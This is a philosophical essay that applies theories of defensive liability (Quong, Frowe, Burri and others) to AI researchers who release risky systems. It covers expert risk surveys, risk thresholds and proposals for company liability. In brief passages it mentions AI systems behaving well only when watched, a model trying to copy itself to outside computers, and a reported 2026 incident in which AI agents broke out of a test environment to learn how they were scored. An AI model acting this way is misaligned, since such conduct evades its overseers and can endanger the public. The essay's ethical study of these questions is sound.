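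She proposes that the missing consideration is willingness to bear the costs. On her *internalisation model*, people may take certain risks for their own benefit only if they are willing to bear at least the foreseeable costs, which includes not using force to shift those costs back to the victim. This separates two rights that Quong treats as one. The pedestrian has no right that the driver stay at home, but she has a right that the driver not make her bear the fatal cost of a trip to the cinema. The pedestrian may therefore kill the driver in self-defence, and the driver may not fight back. McMahan proposed a similar view when he first defended the responsibility account.

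Frowe supports the model with an example about compensation. Bobby's brakes fail through no fault of his own, and his car crashes into Alice's fence. Most people think he owes her for the fence, even though he was allowed to drive and driving benefits everyone. If so, Frowe argues, Alice would have been allowed to damage his car to save the fence, provided the damage was proportionate, and would have owed him nothing.

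Quong gives three arguments against making permission to take risks depend on bearing their costs. One is that compensation is about distributing costs fairly, whereas liability to defensive harm is not. Frowe thinks both follow from one principle about who should bear the cost of a risk, which people can apply before the harm by using force or afterwards by claiming damages. The fence example can't easily settle this disagreement, because someone can accept that Bobby owes money and still doubt that a careful driver is liable to be killed.

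Quong also argues that the model would prohibit too much. Suppose victims of an activity could recover their losses in only 40 percent of cases. If taking a risk were permissible only where the costs could be shifted back, we would have to ban it in the remaining cases. Defensive force is an unreliable way to shift costs because many victims cannot defend themselves. Frowe replies that driving is permissible if a high enough proportion of potential victims can avoid bearing the full cost through defence or compensation.

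Her reply works for property damage and nonfatal injuries, but it is much weaker for fatal accidents. Pedestrians can rarely stop an oncoming car, and the dead cannot collect damages. Most people whom careful drivers kill will bear nearly the whole burden, so it is not clear that driving meets Frowe's condition. She could require only that drivers be willing to bear the burden, whether or not victims can make them do so. But it is less obvious why a willingness that victims cannot enforce should make the risk fairer to the pedestrian.

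Finally, Quong argues that the strict liability courts apply to some abnormally risky activities doesn't show that those activities would be impermissible without it. Frowe answers that Quong still hasn't explained why people may play frisbee if they refuse to pay for the injuries they cause. Quong could explain this by adding the level of risk to his list, since people could not live normal lives if others could demand that they stop everything with a tiny chance of causing harm. Frowe gives much the same reason for allowing risky activities in general.

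Quong raises a further problem for the responsibility account, which Frowe defends. A voter can foresee a very small chance that her vote will help elect a party that later does unjust harm, and a Red Cross doctor can foresee that a soldier she saves may later harm someone unjustly. Quong finds it implausible that taking these risks makes them liable. Frowe replies that taking a risk is never enough for liability. Risk-takers become liable only when the unjust harm will otherwise happen and proportionate force against them will avert it. That makes the voter's liability extremely rare, but if killing her were the only way to stop a murder by the government she helped elect, the account could still imply that she is liable to be killed.

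Frowe concentrates on risks that people take for their own benefit. She thinks the model covers some other risks, but not all. She suggests that a paramedic may differ from the cinema-goer, because other people have appointed the paramedic to carry out duties they all share. If so, she can agree with Quong about the ambulance driver and disagree with him about Conscientious Driver.

The internalisation model shows that Quong's verdict on the driver depends on a contestable inference, from having no right against a risk to having no right against the harm, and that he cannot defend this inference simply by showing that driving is permissible. On balance, though, the model does not refute his verdict.

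### Whether so small a difference can matter so much

Lang doubts that acting "as if" someone lacked rights matters as much as Quong believes. Lang also argues that the contrast between the resident and the driver cannot support the moral status account, partly because the two victims are in the same position. Both are innocent and will die unless they use force, but Quong's explanation refers only to the reasons of the person who endangers them.

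Lang thinks philosophers should take more minimal accounts of liability seriously. Lang (2017) proposed a "Non-Liability First Account", which explains permissions to use defensive force mainly by the fact that the *defender* is not liable. This treats the twin and the pedestrian alike, as many people think we should. But if the driver has done nothing to lose her rights, Lang must still explain why the pedestrian's innocence counts for more than the driver's. Lang's criticism of Quong is therefore stronger than the alternative account. Quong has given a reason for the resident to bear the harm, but it is slight compared with what the resident loses.

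In Richard Marshall's interview *On Permissible Killing*, the legal philosopher Alec Walen objects that small moral differences decide whether a person has forfeited a right, while the consequences of forfeiture are enormous. On Quong's account, for example, peacekeepers may kill duped soldiers to save considerably fewer civilians, but an outsider may not kill even one careful driver to save one pedestrian, although the soldiers and the driver are all blameless. Walen prefers to say that claims against being killed vary in strength. On his view, anyone who poses a threat without a right to do so has a weaker claim than a bystander, a driver who knowingly took a risk has a slightly weaker one still, and forfeiture weakens the claim further.

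Walen also rejects the agent-relative prerogative on which Quong's pedestrian relies. He thinks it would permit far too much self-serving harm, because people could use it against innocent bystanders as well as innocent threats. It also doesn't explain why outsiders may help someone resist an innocent threat but may not help her kill a bystander. Quong limits the prerogative by ruling out wrongful use of other people as a means, which excludes many attacks on bystanders. The objection about outsiders is more serious for Quong. If a passer-by may stop the car to save the pedestrian, even if this kills the driver, the driver's claim must be weaker than the pedestrian's, and Quong cannot explain this by liability or by a prerogative.

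### Control over losing one's rights

Burri agrees with Quong that liability is not a matter of sharing harm fairly. Suppose the pedestrian is 85 and has had a life full of opportunities, while the driver is 30 and has only just begun to escape the effects of a severely disadvantaged childhood. A fair distribution of opportunities might favour saving the driver, but it seems wrong for her liability to depend on their life histories. Burri holds instead that rights come with permissions to enforce them. When someone is about to violate a right, the victim and outsiders may use force that would normally be wrong, and the violator loses some protection against it.

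This doesn't settle who counts as a violator. Burri describes the rival accounts as different compromises between protecting people's rights and letting people control whether they violate others' rights. Thomson's causal account gives potential victims the most protection, while culpability accounts give potential violators the most control. The responsibility and moral status accounts fall in between.

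Burri thinks that Quong gives the resident too little control. Losing part of one's moral protection is so serious that we should be able to justify it to the person who loses it. We can tell a culpable attacker that he should have acted differently, but we can't say this to the resident, who acted as his evidence permitted. Quong's explanation is that the resident took a chance on the twin's guilt, but this isn't advice the resident could have followed at the time.

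She suggests a *subjective impermissibility account*. A person is liable if their act is impermissible given either their evidence or their beliefs, and it then threatens harm that the facts do not justify. Neither the resident nor the driver would be liable. Someone who kills an innocent person because a gunman has ordered it would be liable, even if duress removes the blame, because the act is impermissible and the killer knows it. The account therefore supports Quong's verdict about the father whose son terrorists have kidnapped, without adopting his explanation. It can also hold a person liable for an act that his evidence permits but he believes to be murder, which Quong's account cannot do because it ignores beliefs.

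On Burri's proposal, the duped soldiers would not be liable, because they acted permissibly on their evidence and beliefs, and the peacekeepers would have to let them destroy the village. Burri admits that this is counterintuitive, but not enough to make her give up the requirement of control. The strength of her objection to Quong therefore depends on how much one doubts that the peacekeepers may shoot in Duped Soldiers. For anyone sure that they may, blameless people can lose their right to life, and Burri's requirement is too strict. But if Christie is right that the uniforms and the peacekeeping mandate influence our reactions to the case, Quong has a much weaker reply to Burri.

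## What counts as an AI researcher's evidence

Quong and Burri disagree about the resident, but both make liability depend partly on the agent's evidence. It is often unclear what an AI researcher's evidence includes.

### The Phone case

Quong discusses whose knowledge matters in a case called Phone, which Christie quotes. Albert is about to press a button on his phone and doesn't believe this could hurt anyone. But somebody may have turned the phone into a detonator for a bomb, and a person with an advanced degree in electronics could see this. Albert has no such training. Quong concludes that the risk doesn't seem foreseeable to Albert, although some other people would recognise it from the same evidence.

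A person's evidence depends on what they can infer as well as what is in front of them. An electronics engineer who pressed the button couldn't excuse herself by pointing out that most people would have noticed nothing.

AI researchers are usually in the engineer's position. Suppose test records show that a model behaves well only when it has signs that someone is watching. A member of the public might see only pages of text, while a researcher who tests models would see a warning. But someone who designs cooling systems for data centres may know as little about deceptive models as Albert knows about detonators. It seems fair to expect researchers to see what a competent person with their training would see, but not what the best-informed person in the field would.

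A researcher might reply that nobody could have predicted exactly how a system did harm. Abungu (2026) argues in *Negligence Law Should Address the Foreseeability of Harms* that the law misallocates responsibility when it treats a harm as unforeseeable because the route to it was novel, complex or obscure. The same reasoning suits Quong's account, since he describes the typical liable person as someone whose act "foreseeably might result in harm" to others. The engineer needs to see that the phone might set off a bomb, but not who tampered with it. Likewise, a researcher with evidence that a system may escape control need not foresee whom it would hurt. There must still be evidence that serious harm might result, because almost any new technology could conceivably do some damage.

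### Evidence that a researcher could have sought

In Phone, Albert has the evidence but cannot interpret it. Other people could interpret the evidence but never look for it. The evidence a person *possesses* is what they have learned. The evidence *available* to them also includes what they could have learned with reasonable effort.

In another version of Christie's trolley case, Albert isn't malicious. He diverts the trolley because he believes it will otherwise kill the five, but if he had looked carefully down the track, he would have seen an obstacle that would have stopped it. Christie says diverting it was impermissible on the evidence, so he must be counting the obstacle as part of Albert's evidence even though Albert never saw it.

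Goodrich's *In Defense of Moderation* (2023) presents a harder case. Anne, a lifeguard, pulls a drowning infant from a pool and performs standard CPR, but the infant dies. A procedure designed for infants would have worked. Anne doesn't know about it because she left her training early to smoke, aware that she might miss something important. Goodrich calls her knowingly reckless and culpable for her ignorance. But her failure happened when she left the training. By the time she reaches the pool, she can't do anything about her ignorance, and the evidence she has supports standard CPR.

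A researcher about to release a model can still easily test it for dangerous behaviour, just as Albert could still have looked down the track. Another researcher may have decided months ago not to record what the model did, and can't recover that evidence now. Because Quong's clauses apply to particular acts, the natural way to judge the second researcher is to apply them to that earlier decision.

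A person can always run another test, so the available evidence can't include everything they might have discovered. How much people should investigate plausibly depends on the stakes, the effort required, and whether they have any reason to suspect a problem. A host with an allergic guest should read the label on the cake but needn't send a slice to a laboratory. A month of testing is a small burden if a system could threaten many lives.

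Nobody knows what an unrun test would have shown, but a researcher who skips one knows that she hasn't checked. That fact is part of the evidence she possesses, so from her point of view the system is riskier than one that has passed. Even a philosopher who counts only possessed evidence can therefore say that releasing the untested system was wrong. If we counted available evidence instead, and the test would have found nothing, that evidence might seem to support safety, and a careless researcher would get credit for a result she never saw.

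### When colleagues disagree

Much of what researchers know about risk comes from other researchers. Philosophers disagree about how confident someone should remain when a *peer*, a person just as well informed and good at reasoning, reaches a different conclusion. Suppose two equally skilled accountants add up the same column and get different totals. On the *conciliatory* view, both should become much less confident, because either could have made the mistake. On the *steadfast* view, the one who added correctly may remain confident, because her calculation supports her answer.

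The conciliatory view fits better with Quong's preference for publicly checkable standards, because outsiders can more easily find out what a researcher's colleagues told her than whether her private reasoning was sound.

A researcher can take her colleagues' risk estimates seriously while thinking they are probably wrong. Suppose her own analysis puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1 percent, while respected colleagues put it at 10 percent. If she thinks there is a one in ten chance that they are right and she is wrong, her overall estimate should be 0.9 × 0.1 percent plus 0.1 × 10 percent, or about 1.1 percent, which is eleven times her original figure. To stay below 0.2 percent, she would have to give them no more than about a one in a hundred chance of being right.

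This method gives high estimates a lot of influence. A weighted geometric average, which some forecasters prefer, would give her only about 0.16 percent. But the simpler calculation is appropriate if she thinks one of the two figures is correct but isn't sure which.

The reasons an AI researcher's colleagues disagree with her matter more than how many of them do. Ten colleagues who all rely on the same essay give her little more evidence than one of them would. Being good at building AI systems doesn't make someone good at predicting their effects on society, so not every colleague is her peer on this question.

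### Results that stay inside the safety team

In a large company, the people who build a system may not be the ones who test it for danger. Suppose a safety team finds that a model tries to copy itself to outside computers, and managers keep the finding to themselves. An engineer in another department, unaware of the finding, continues to make the model faster. The company has the evidence in a sense, but the engineer doesn't. Quong considers each person's act separately, so managers who know the result and release the model anyway could be liable when the engineer is not.

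The engineer may reasonably rely on the safety team's approval, since she can't repeat every test herself. She has less reason to rely on it if she knows that managers have overruled the team before or have stopped sharing results. If she avoids asking because she suspects the answer, she resembles Anne.

*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a risk report that Anthropic, an AI company, published in redacted form in August 2026. Companies can have good security reasons for redacting such reports, so a redaction is not a sign of danger. But anyone who can read the full report has evidence that the public lacks.

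Christie objects that defenders often can't discover a threatener's evidence, and he illustrates this with Phone. Betty knows about the bomb and can stop Albert only by killing him, but she can't tell whether he has a degree in electronics, so she can't tell whether he is liable. Outsiders can check an AI researcher's expertise more easily, because many researchers publish their work, but it is much harder to check which test results a researcher has seen. An outsider who learns that a company suppressed a result cannot infer that any particular employee is liable.

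### Evidence from people with a stake

Much of the evidence about a company's systems comes from the company itself. The company's interest in the answer affects how much its reports can show, though it doesn't make them false. A company's claim that a system is safe is evidence of safety only if the company would be less likely to say this about a dangerous system.

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a system is dangerous. Independent testers would pass 95 percent of safe systems and 10 percent of dangerous ones. If they pass this system, her estimate should fall to about 1.2 percent. The company's own reviewers, who are under pressure to approve products, would pass 95 percent of safe systems but also 60 percent of dangerous ones. Their approval should lower her estimate only to about 6.6 percent.

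People who issue warnings can have interests too. Safety researchers earn their living from the belief that AI is dangerous, and a company may benefit if the public thinks its products are very powerful. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech news article, describes interviews with current and former staff of the largest AI laboratories. When one interview turned to marketing, a current researcher encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because a laboratory pays her. A warning is more credible when the speaker gives something up to make it, as when somebody resigns in protest.

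Researchers also have an interest in how they interpret their results, since their salaries may depend on continuing the research. On Quong's account, wishful thinking doesn't change whether they are liable, because liability doesn't depend on what they believe.

### Expert estimates of catastrophic risk

Anyone working on advanced AI in late 2026 could easily have found the published estimates of how dangerous it is, so those estimates are part of their available evidence.

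Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) covers the 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The latest survey dates from December 2024, but its results came out only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, the organisers invited 19,874 people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10 percent replied, and the organisers analysed 1,580 responses.

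Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. In this method, experts give estimates over several rounds and see one another's reasons between rounds. Playtech's Romanian news article *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* summarises a smaller poll that the publication Cybernews took in October 2026.

| Who answered, and when | What they judged | Result | Source |
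|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 (1,321 answers) | Chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) |
| AI researchers, December 2024 (1,489 answers to three versions of the question) | The same outcome | Mean 18.2%; 51% of respondents said at least 10%, and 26% said at least 25% | Portfolio |
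| 272 AI experts, late 2025 | Chance that AI with dangerous capabilities causes a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue | Mean 21.5% | Saeri and colleagues |
| Forecasters in an earlier tournament | Chance that AI causes human extinction this century | Roughly 3% | Saeri and colleagues |
| 103 AI researchers, 1–9 October 2026 | Whether self-improving AI could pose a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4% very plausible, 33.3% somewhat plausible, 7.8% not at all plausible | Playtech |

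These figures measure different things. Saeri and colleagues counted a harm as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than 100 billion dollars in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, so their 21.5 percent covers more than mass death. They also warn that their figures summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. Still, 48.5 percent of the researchers in the October poll expected AI to be good for humanity in the long term.

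Answers also vary with the wording of the question. In the December 2024 survey, respondents gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the organisers asked about the automation of every occupation, the date moved to 2098, and the organisers could not fully explain the gap. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises how the 2023 survey framed its question about extinction. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings about the series have led people to underestimate how robust its method is.

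The response rate was 10 percent, and people who worry about AI may have been more likely to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* shows how large such an effect can be. People who had chosen to attend a discussion at Harvard put the risk at 50.5 percent on average beforehand, though the organisers had also changed the wording slightly. On the other hand, the December 2024 sample probably included too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. Its answers were more than 18 months old when they were published.

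Public warnings grew stronger in 2026. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that a 10 percent chance of AI killing everyone within a decade "doesn't seem an unreasonable estimate", though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports a similar figure from a current Anthropic researcher, who described current risks as low. In the SMARTmania article, one lab employee put the chance of extinction at about half and another at no less than 10 percent. The interviewers say their sample is not representative, because they recruited through their own contacts and spoke to a disproportionate number of safety staff.

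Researchers in late 2026 also have evidence from existing systems. SMARTmania reports that in July, hundreds of AI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked another company, mainly to discover how the test would score them. According to Saeri and colleagues, the International AI Safety Report, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, lists a catastrophic loss of control among the threats from AI. Researchers can use such a list to decide what to look for, but not to judge how likely it is.

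### The sceptics' reasons

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) collects the views of several prominent sceptics. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, said in 2024 that it was "very unlikely and speculative" that AI would get out of control and destroy humanity. She doubted that a superintelligent system would fail to care about human values. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, was sceptical of speculative predictions about AI's future abilities. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru regards talk of extinction as a diversion by people who have invested heavily in AI companies.

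Gebru's criticism belongs to what Swoboda and colleagues call the Distraction Argument. The argument is that talk of extinction increases investment in AI and lets technology executives dominate public debate, drawing attention away from present harms such as misinformation and biased algorithms. Swoboda and colleagues reply that there is no evidence the talk caused the investment, and that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for both. They add that many academics and others without a commercial interest have signed public warnings.

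Even if the Distraction Argument were sound, it would show that people should spend less time discussing extinction, not that extinction is improbable. It does give a reason to discount warnings from executives who profit from them. Mitchell's argument bears directly on the probability, so a researcher who finds it convincing has a reason for a low estimate. But her remark predates the attack of July 2026. That attack showed that AI systems could pursue a goal by means their developers had not authorised, though not that they would harm people on purpose.

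*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of AI risk from below 0.01 percent to 99.9 percent. The list is second-hand, and the estimates are for different outcomes, so it is better evidence of how much people disagree than of the actual risk.

### Where a reasonable estimate ends

On this evidence, a researcher could reasonably put the chance that AI will cause extinction or permanent disempowerment at anywhere from about 1 percent to 30 percent or somewhat more. An estimate near 1 percent suits someone who largely agrees with the sceptics but gives their opponents about a one in ten chance of being right. Estimates near the top of the range are not unusual, since about a quarter of the researchers who answered in December 2024 gave 25 percent or more. These limits are judgements, and a new discovery could change them.

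An estimate below about 0.1 percent is much harder to defend. Anyone who gives one is treating half of the surveyed researchers as almost certainly wrong about their own field, and would need a strong argument that others could examine. Near-certainty of disaster is also hard to defend, because most experts have seen the arguments for it and disagree.

The range applies to AI as a whole over an unspecified period, whereas clause (a) concerns one person's act. Somebody who builds a small model for reading X-rays may add almost nothing to the risk, and a safety researcher may reduce it. One interviewed researcher who gave a high estimate said he would leave if he didn't believe his work directly lowered the danger. A researcher who knows a particular system's test results and safeguards has much better evidence about it than surveys provide, and so may have a far narrower range.

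Philosophers also dispute whether the same evidence can support more than one estimate of a risk. If it can, an act might be permissible if the risk is estimated at 1 percent but not at 20 percent, and the evidence alone would not settle which estimate to use. Some acts would be unjustified even at the lowest reasonable estimate, and others would be justified even at the highest. For acts in between, there is good reason to presume that the researcher is not liable, because mistakenly holding them liable would deny them protection they still have.

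## The researcher whose evidence supports safety

Suppose a researcher leads the development of an AI system that designs medicines. Competent outside testers find nothing dangerous in it, nobody hides a result from her, and similar systems have run for years without trouble. Given her evidence, properly weighed, the chance of a catastrophe is about one in a million. She releases the system, and because of a flaw that no available test could have revealed, it starts making a lethal virus in automated laboratories. Millions of people will die unless somebody intervenes.

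An estimate that low would be very hard to defend for AI as a whole, but she is judging a single system that she knows well.

The first question on Quong's account is whether the release was permissible on her evidence. It seems to satisfy his three conditions for careful driving, since the risk falls on everybody alike, any harm would be a side effect, and new medicines benefit people widely. The next step is to set aside any evidence she had that the people at risk lacked rights. She had none, so the release remains permissible and clause (a) is false. She was wrong about what the system would do, but she never relied on anyone having lost a right, so she is not liable to defensive harm. This verdict is an inference from Quong's clauses, and he has not stated it himself.

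Clause (b) also seems to be false. Quong thinks that people who had no right against a risk have no right against the resulting harm. Nobody could reasonably have demanded that she withhold a useful system over a one-in-a-million risk, so on his view she hasn't violated the rights of even the people whom the virus is about to kill. Readers who find this unbelievable have a reason to reject his inference from risk to harm, as Frowe does.

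The researcher isn't liable on the culpability account either, because she is not to blame, but she probably is liable on the responsibility account. McMahan holds the careful driver liable, but not the man whose telephone a villain has wired to a bomb, because only the driver knows that she is doing something risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the worry that this is only a difference of degree, since the man's evidence also leaves some tiny chance that his phone is rigged. The researcher's risk may be almost as small as his, but like the driver she knows that her kind of work can kill people. McMahan would need to explain whether her liability depends on the size of the risk or only on her awareness of it.

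One objection to McMahan is weaker in the AI case. Critics ask why the driver should bear the whole harm when the pedestrian also knew that walking beside a road was dangerous, and some suggest that tossing a coin would be fairer. But a pedestrian can keep away from busy roads, whereas hardly anyone can avoid a virus that spreads around the world. Only the researcher chose to take the risk, though she did so partly for her victims' benefit, while the driver was just going to the cinema.

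### Misled staff and duped soldiers

Suppose the tests did reveal the danger, but executives falsified the results. The staff who release the system have excellent evidence that it is safe. The soldiers in Duped Soldiers also have excellent evidence that the civilians they are attacking are terrorists, because someone has tricked them. Neither the staff nor the soldiers are to blame, and both will kill innocent people unless somebody stops them. On Quong's account, only the soldiers are liable. Their attack is permissible only if the civilians have forfeited their right to life, whereas the release is permissible because the system seems safe.

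According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Clark finds this restriction implausible. He thinks mistakes about whether an act endangers anyone can also make a person liable.

A simpler pair of cases supports him. Two demolition crews are each about to blow up a house with five innocent people inside. One crew has convincing but false evidence that the people are terrorists about to set off a bomb, and the other has convincing but false evidence that the house is empty. On Quong's account, a passer-by could treat the crew that expects to kill terrorists as liable, but not the crew that expects to kill nobody.

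It is hard to see why the five people should have less protection against the crew that thinks the house is empty. They have done nothing to lose their rights, and either crew would stop at once if it learned the truth. Quong describes mistaken attackers as people who act in ways they ought to know would be wrong unless others lacked rights. But the crew that thinks the house is empty also ought to know that blowing it up would be wrong if people were inside, so the two crews differ only in what they assume.

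Quong could answer that the content of each crew's belief matters. The crew that expects to kill terrorists has decided that particular people's lives no longer count against the explosion, while the crew that believes the house is empty has passed judgement on nobody. People who intend to kill also have an obvious reason to check again, because they know that a death is almost certain and that only the victim's guilt could justify it. A crew with good evidence that a house is empty has less reason to do so.

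On this answer, the crew that expects to kill terrorists treats its victims worse in one sense. But the answer doesn't explain why that should decide who loses the right to life when both crews are blameless and have checked as carefully as anyone could ask. The contrast between the staff and the soldiers is therefore a weak point in Quong's account. Someone who wants to treat them alike could hold the staff liable too, as McMahan probably would, or deny that the soldiers are liable, as Burri does.

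The disagreement matters less as the number of people in danger grows. If twelve misled employees were about to kill five people, nobody could justify killing the twelve as the lesser evil. If their system were about to kill millions, seriously harming the employees could be justified as the lesser evil even though they had lost no rights. Liability would still affect whether anyone owed them compensation. It would also affect whether they could permissibly fight back, since philosophers disagree about whether people may resist harm inflicted on them as the lesser evil.

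### How low the risk must be

The verdict on the well-supported researcher depends on the release being permissible given her evidence, and at some level of risk it would not be. Quong's clauses don't specify that level. We can look for a threshold by considering either the risk to each person or the expected number of deaths.

If a system has a chance *p* of killing everyone, each person's risk of dying from it is also *p*, and the expected number of deaths is *p* times the world's population of roughly 8 billion. For comparison, the World Health Organization estimated about 1.19 million road deaths in 2021, or 15 for every 100,000 people.

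| Source of the risk | Each person's chance of death | Expected deaths | Each person's risk compared with a year of road traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A release with *p* = one in a million | 0.0001% | 8,000 | 1/150 |
| A release with *p* = one in 100,000 | 0.001% | 80,000 | 1/15 |
| A release with *p* = 5 percent | 5% | 400 million | About 330 times |
| Road traffic worldwide, one year | 0.015% | 1.19 million | 1 |

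The expected deaths are averages over all possible outcomes. With a one-in-a-million risk, the most likely outcome by far is that nobody dies. The 5 percent figure is the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, who were estimating the risk from future AI advances in general, not from one release.

Quong's theory of rights is built on individual claims. It asks what one person can reasonably demand of another, so it starts from the chance of death that each person faces. The release gives each person a one in 100,000 chance of death, the same risk that the drive to the cinema in Frowe's example gives a pedestrian. If the pedestrian can't demand that the driver stay at home, it isn't obvious that any one person can demand that the researcher withhold a system that might cure diseases. Having 8 billion other people with the same complaint doesn't make any one person's complaint stronger.

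A theory that adds up expected deaths would condemn many more releases. The trip to the cinema, if it endangers one pedestrian, carries 0.00001 expected deaths, while the release carries 80,000. Suppose the system's only benefit is a treatment that will save 1,000 people with a rare disease. At a risk of one in a million, someone who adds up deaths would forbid the release, because it would save 1,000 people but kill 8,000 on average. Someone who compares people one at a time would allow it, because each patient will certainly die without the treatment and everyone else faces only a minute risk.

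However, comparing people one at a time can't be enough. A patient's certain death is worse than a 5 percent chance of death, so that method alone would allow a researcher to take a 5 percent risk of killing everyone to save a single patient. Quong isn't committed to this. His list of considerations is open-ended and includes the importance of the activity, so he could add the number of people at risk. The more weight he gave that number, the closer he would come to a theory that adds up deaths.

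The two approaches agree when a system benefits everyone equally. If the system gives each person enough to outweigh a one-in-a-million risk, the total benefit also outweighs the total risk. The approaches disagree mainly when a few people receive most of the benefit, such as the patients in the example or the shareholders of an AI company.

Alternatively, the release might be wrong because of the expected deaths even though no individual has a right against it. Clause (b) would then be false, and the researcher would not be liable however many people she endangered. On Bowen and Goodrich's view she could still be liable, because it doesn't require a liable person's act to wrong anyone.

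The number of releases matters too. If companies made 1,000 releases a year, each with an independent one in 100,000 chance of killing everyone, the yearly risk would be about 1 percent, more than sixty times the risk from road traffic. To keep the yearly risk no higher than that of road traffic, each release would need a risk below about one in 7 million. Quong measures the risk of each trip separately, but he bases the permission to drive on the practice as a whole. A general permission to release systems with a one in 100,000 risk would be very hard to justify to the people it put at risk, even if any single release looked acceptable.

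*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a legal article about states' duty to regulate AI, takes a stricter position than either approach. It argues that no legitimate aim, including medical research and national defence, could justify AI development if the unintended result were human extinction. This is plausible as a judgement on the outcome, but it gives little guidance to somebody who doesn't know the outcome. Almost any powerful technology could conceivably lead to disaster, so researchers need to know what probability of disaster is too high.

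Road risk is only a rough guide, since people may tolerate too many road deaths. Still, a 5 percent risk of killing everyone is far too high on either approach, except on the one-at-a-time comparison that leads to absurd results. A researcher can't claim that evidence of such a risk supports safety. At one in a million, a single widely useful release is plausibly permissible and the researcher keeps her rights. At one in 100,000, she may also keep them on Quong's account, but mainly because his theory focuses on what individuals can demand, and the release could still be seriously wrong.

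### Costs that no company could pay

Frowe would also ask who will bear the costs if the risk leads to harm. Her internalisation model requires people who take risks for their own benefit to be willing to bear those costs, and it requires that enough of their potential victims be able to make them do so. A driver can pay for a broken fence, but neither a researcher nor her employer could pay for a catastrophe.

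Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, cites one estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion and notes that Hurricane Katrina caused about $125 billion in damage. Lawyers call a party "judgment-proof" when it can't pay all the damages it owes. A judgment-proof company has less reason to be careful because it will never pay more than it has, and its victims bear the rest of the loss.

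Applied strictly, Frowe's standard would forbid anyone to take even the slightest risk of human extinction for their own benefit, because there would be nobody left to compensate. This seems too strict for a risk of one in a billion. Relaxing the standard to require only a willingness to compensate would make it far too easy to meet, because a promise to compensate people for human extinction is worthless. The researcher who designs medicines may avoid this problem, since she takes the risk partly for other people's benefit and Frowe doesn't claim that the model covers every such risk.

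Several proposals would make AI companies pay more of the costs they create:

- **Near-catastrophes.** In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast episode, the legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposes changing tort law so that people could sue AI companies over disasters that are "nearly catastrophic". Companies would then have to pay while there were still courts and claimants.
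- **Shared liability.** Friedman would make the other leading AI companies cover the damages that the responsible company couldn't pay. Each company's share would depend on how risky it was, judged by measures such as its computing power and its revenue from AI.
- **Strict liability.** Tsalidis (2026), in *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, a proposal from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with risks from AI, would apply the strict liability rule for ultrahazardous activities to developers of the most powerful systems if those systems cause catastrophic harm.

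Strict liability would make the biggest difference to the employer of the researcher whose evidence supported safety. According to an essay in Noema, AI developers in the United States are legally liable only if they failed to take well-established precautions that claimants can prove would have prevented the harm. Under that rule, a company that took every such precaution would owe nothing for the virus, but under strict liability it would owe damages even though nobody there was at fault.

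Friedman's scheme deals more directly with the inability to pay. It would also give companies a reason to watch one another, since each could end up paying for the others' disasters. But a company might take more risks if its rivals shared the bill. Friedman's main answer is to make the responsible company exhaust its own funds first, though he notes that bankrupting a company on the verge of a safety breakthrough could do more harm than good. The scheme would help the victims of a disaster like Katrina, but it would do much less for the victims of a severe pandemic, who might be dead or too numerous for the whole industry to compensate.

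These proposals concern legal debts, but they could indirectly affect a researcher's moral liability. If releasing a powerful AI system is abnormally risky in Quong's sense, as keeping tigers is, the release might be permissible only if Friedman's scheme for sharing the costs is in place. Whether the release is abnormally risky depends on whether an activity counts as such because harm is likely or because the harm would be enormous. Quong's discussion of tigers doesn't settle this, since a tiger attack is both more likely than an AI catastrophe and much less destructive.

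However, paying damages can't replace an account of defensive liability. Even if an AI company were fully insured against legal claims, that wouldn't settle what rights its staff have.

No published work appears to address that question, on Quong's account or its rivals. Legal scholars have written about what states must do to prevent AI disasters and what companies should pay for them. Philosophers who connect defensive harm with AI have asked what principles a machine should follow when it has to decide whom to harm.

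### A researcher who expects the worst

On Quong's account, what a researcher believes or wants doesn't affect liability. Christie's malicious trolley case shows why this is a problem. Albert diverts a trolley to murder Betty, and his evidence happens to justify the diversion. Christie calls him doubly culpable, for ignoring the evidence and for doing what he believes is impermissible.

An AI researcher could be in the same position. Suppose he has the careful researcher's excellent test results but irrationally dismisses them. He thinks the system will probably kill thousands of people, but he releases it anyway because he wants the fame. The system turns out to be as dangerous as he feared. On Quong's account he isn't liable, since the release was permissible on his evidence. He is liable on the culpability account and on Burri's, because the release was impermissible given his beliefs.

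Quong's treatment of bluffing makes this verdict look even stranger. In a case Christie quotes, a man points an unloaded gun at a woman to frighten her and says he is going to kill her. Quong holds him liable because people have a right against such threats. So a researcher who expects to kill thousands of people, and is about to do so, keeps all his rights, even though a man who endangers nobody can lose some of his.

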